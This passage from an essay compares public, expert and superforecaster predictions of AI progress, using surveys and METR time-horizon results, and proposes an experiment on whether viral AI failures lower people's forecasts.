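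Nor does using AI, or finding it useful, necessarily make people optimistic about it. In the February survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that younger adults used chatbots more, yet those under 30 were more likely than older adults to expect AI to harm society and themselves. Among all chatbot users, 61% said the tools made them more productive and 9% said they made them less productive. Among all adults, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over 20 years and 16% expected a positive one.

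Experts are more hopeful than the public about AI. In Pew's 2024 comparison, 56% of AI experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the same period, and 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected a positive effect. The experts' figures are close, but the public's differ by 25 percentage points. This may be because people who join a forecasting panel and answer repeated surveys about AI come to see it differently from most people.

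All three groups on the panel expected AI to improve much more slowly than it had been improving. They predicted that the longest 80% time horizon would be between 3 and 3.5 hours by the end of 2026. Going from there to eight hours takes fewer than one and a half doublings. The public expected AI to reach eight hours in 2037, which implies about seven years per doubling. The experts' date of 2030 implies nearly three years, and the superforecasters' date of 2028 implies more than a year. METR had measured a doubling time of 131 days. Medians from separate questions need not fit together exactly, but this gap is too large to explain that way.

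The near-term forecasts were out of date before the survey closed. On 8 May, METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the model's 80% horizon as 3 hours 6 minutes, which is less than the four hours in Naam's account but already above the public's median forecast for December.

The panel had also underestimated progress in mathematics. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected those forecasts from 277 experts between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* dates OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper to 8 September 2026, less than a year after the survey closed. A 60% chance over 15 years, if constant from year to year, implies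 about a 6% chance in the first year. Together with the time-horizon answers, this early success suggests that experts expected too little, although one such success does not prove that the forecast was unreasonable.

### Testing the effect of erratic behaviour

The surveys cannot show that viral failures caused these low forecasts. In February 2026, the car-wash question spread online, Anthropic released a record-breaking model, and Pew ran its survey. Even if Pew had asked about AI's ability before and after these events, nobody could have separated the effect of the car-wash question from that of the new model. People who follow AI closely also see more of both the failures and the records.

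The laboratory experiments on how people draw inferences about AI come closer to testing whether erratic behaviour changes views of AI progress, because researchers chose which mistakes people saw. But the experiments mostly measured trust in one tool or predictions about its next answer. Someone can lose trust in a chatbot and still think that AI is improving fast, especially if they remember how much worse AI was a year earlier.

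An experiment that isolates the effect would have to show people change over time. Researchers could give each participant the results of two models released a year apart on the same 20 tasks, with average accuracy rising from 50% to 70%. Participants would fall at random into four groups:

- The first group would see a newer model that does about equally well on every task.
- For the second, the newer model would have the same average but fail a task that children find easy.
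- The third would see the same average with a solution to a famous problem.
- The fourth would see both the childish failure and the famous solution.

A fifth group could see the even results with several attempts at each task, some of which fail. This would test the effect of inconsistency separately from that of unevenness.

Everyone would then estimate the newer model's chance of success on several new tasks, and the chance that a model released a year later would succeed. Separate questions would cover trust, worry and whether the pace of progress is too fast. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the usual 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups requires about 400 people per group, or 2,000 across all five groups.

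The pattern of answers would matter more than the average. It would be sensible for people to lower their estimates for similar tasks after seeing a childish failure. If they also lowered their estimates for checked mathematics, where the results had not changed, they would be making the same mistake as the argument from failure. If a famous proof raised their forecasts for managing an office, they would be making the opposite mistake. Because the forecasts concern real tasks, the researchers could test the next year's models to see which group's forecasts were closest.
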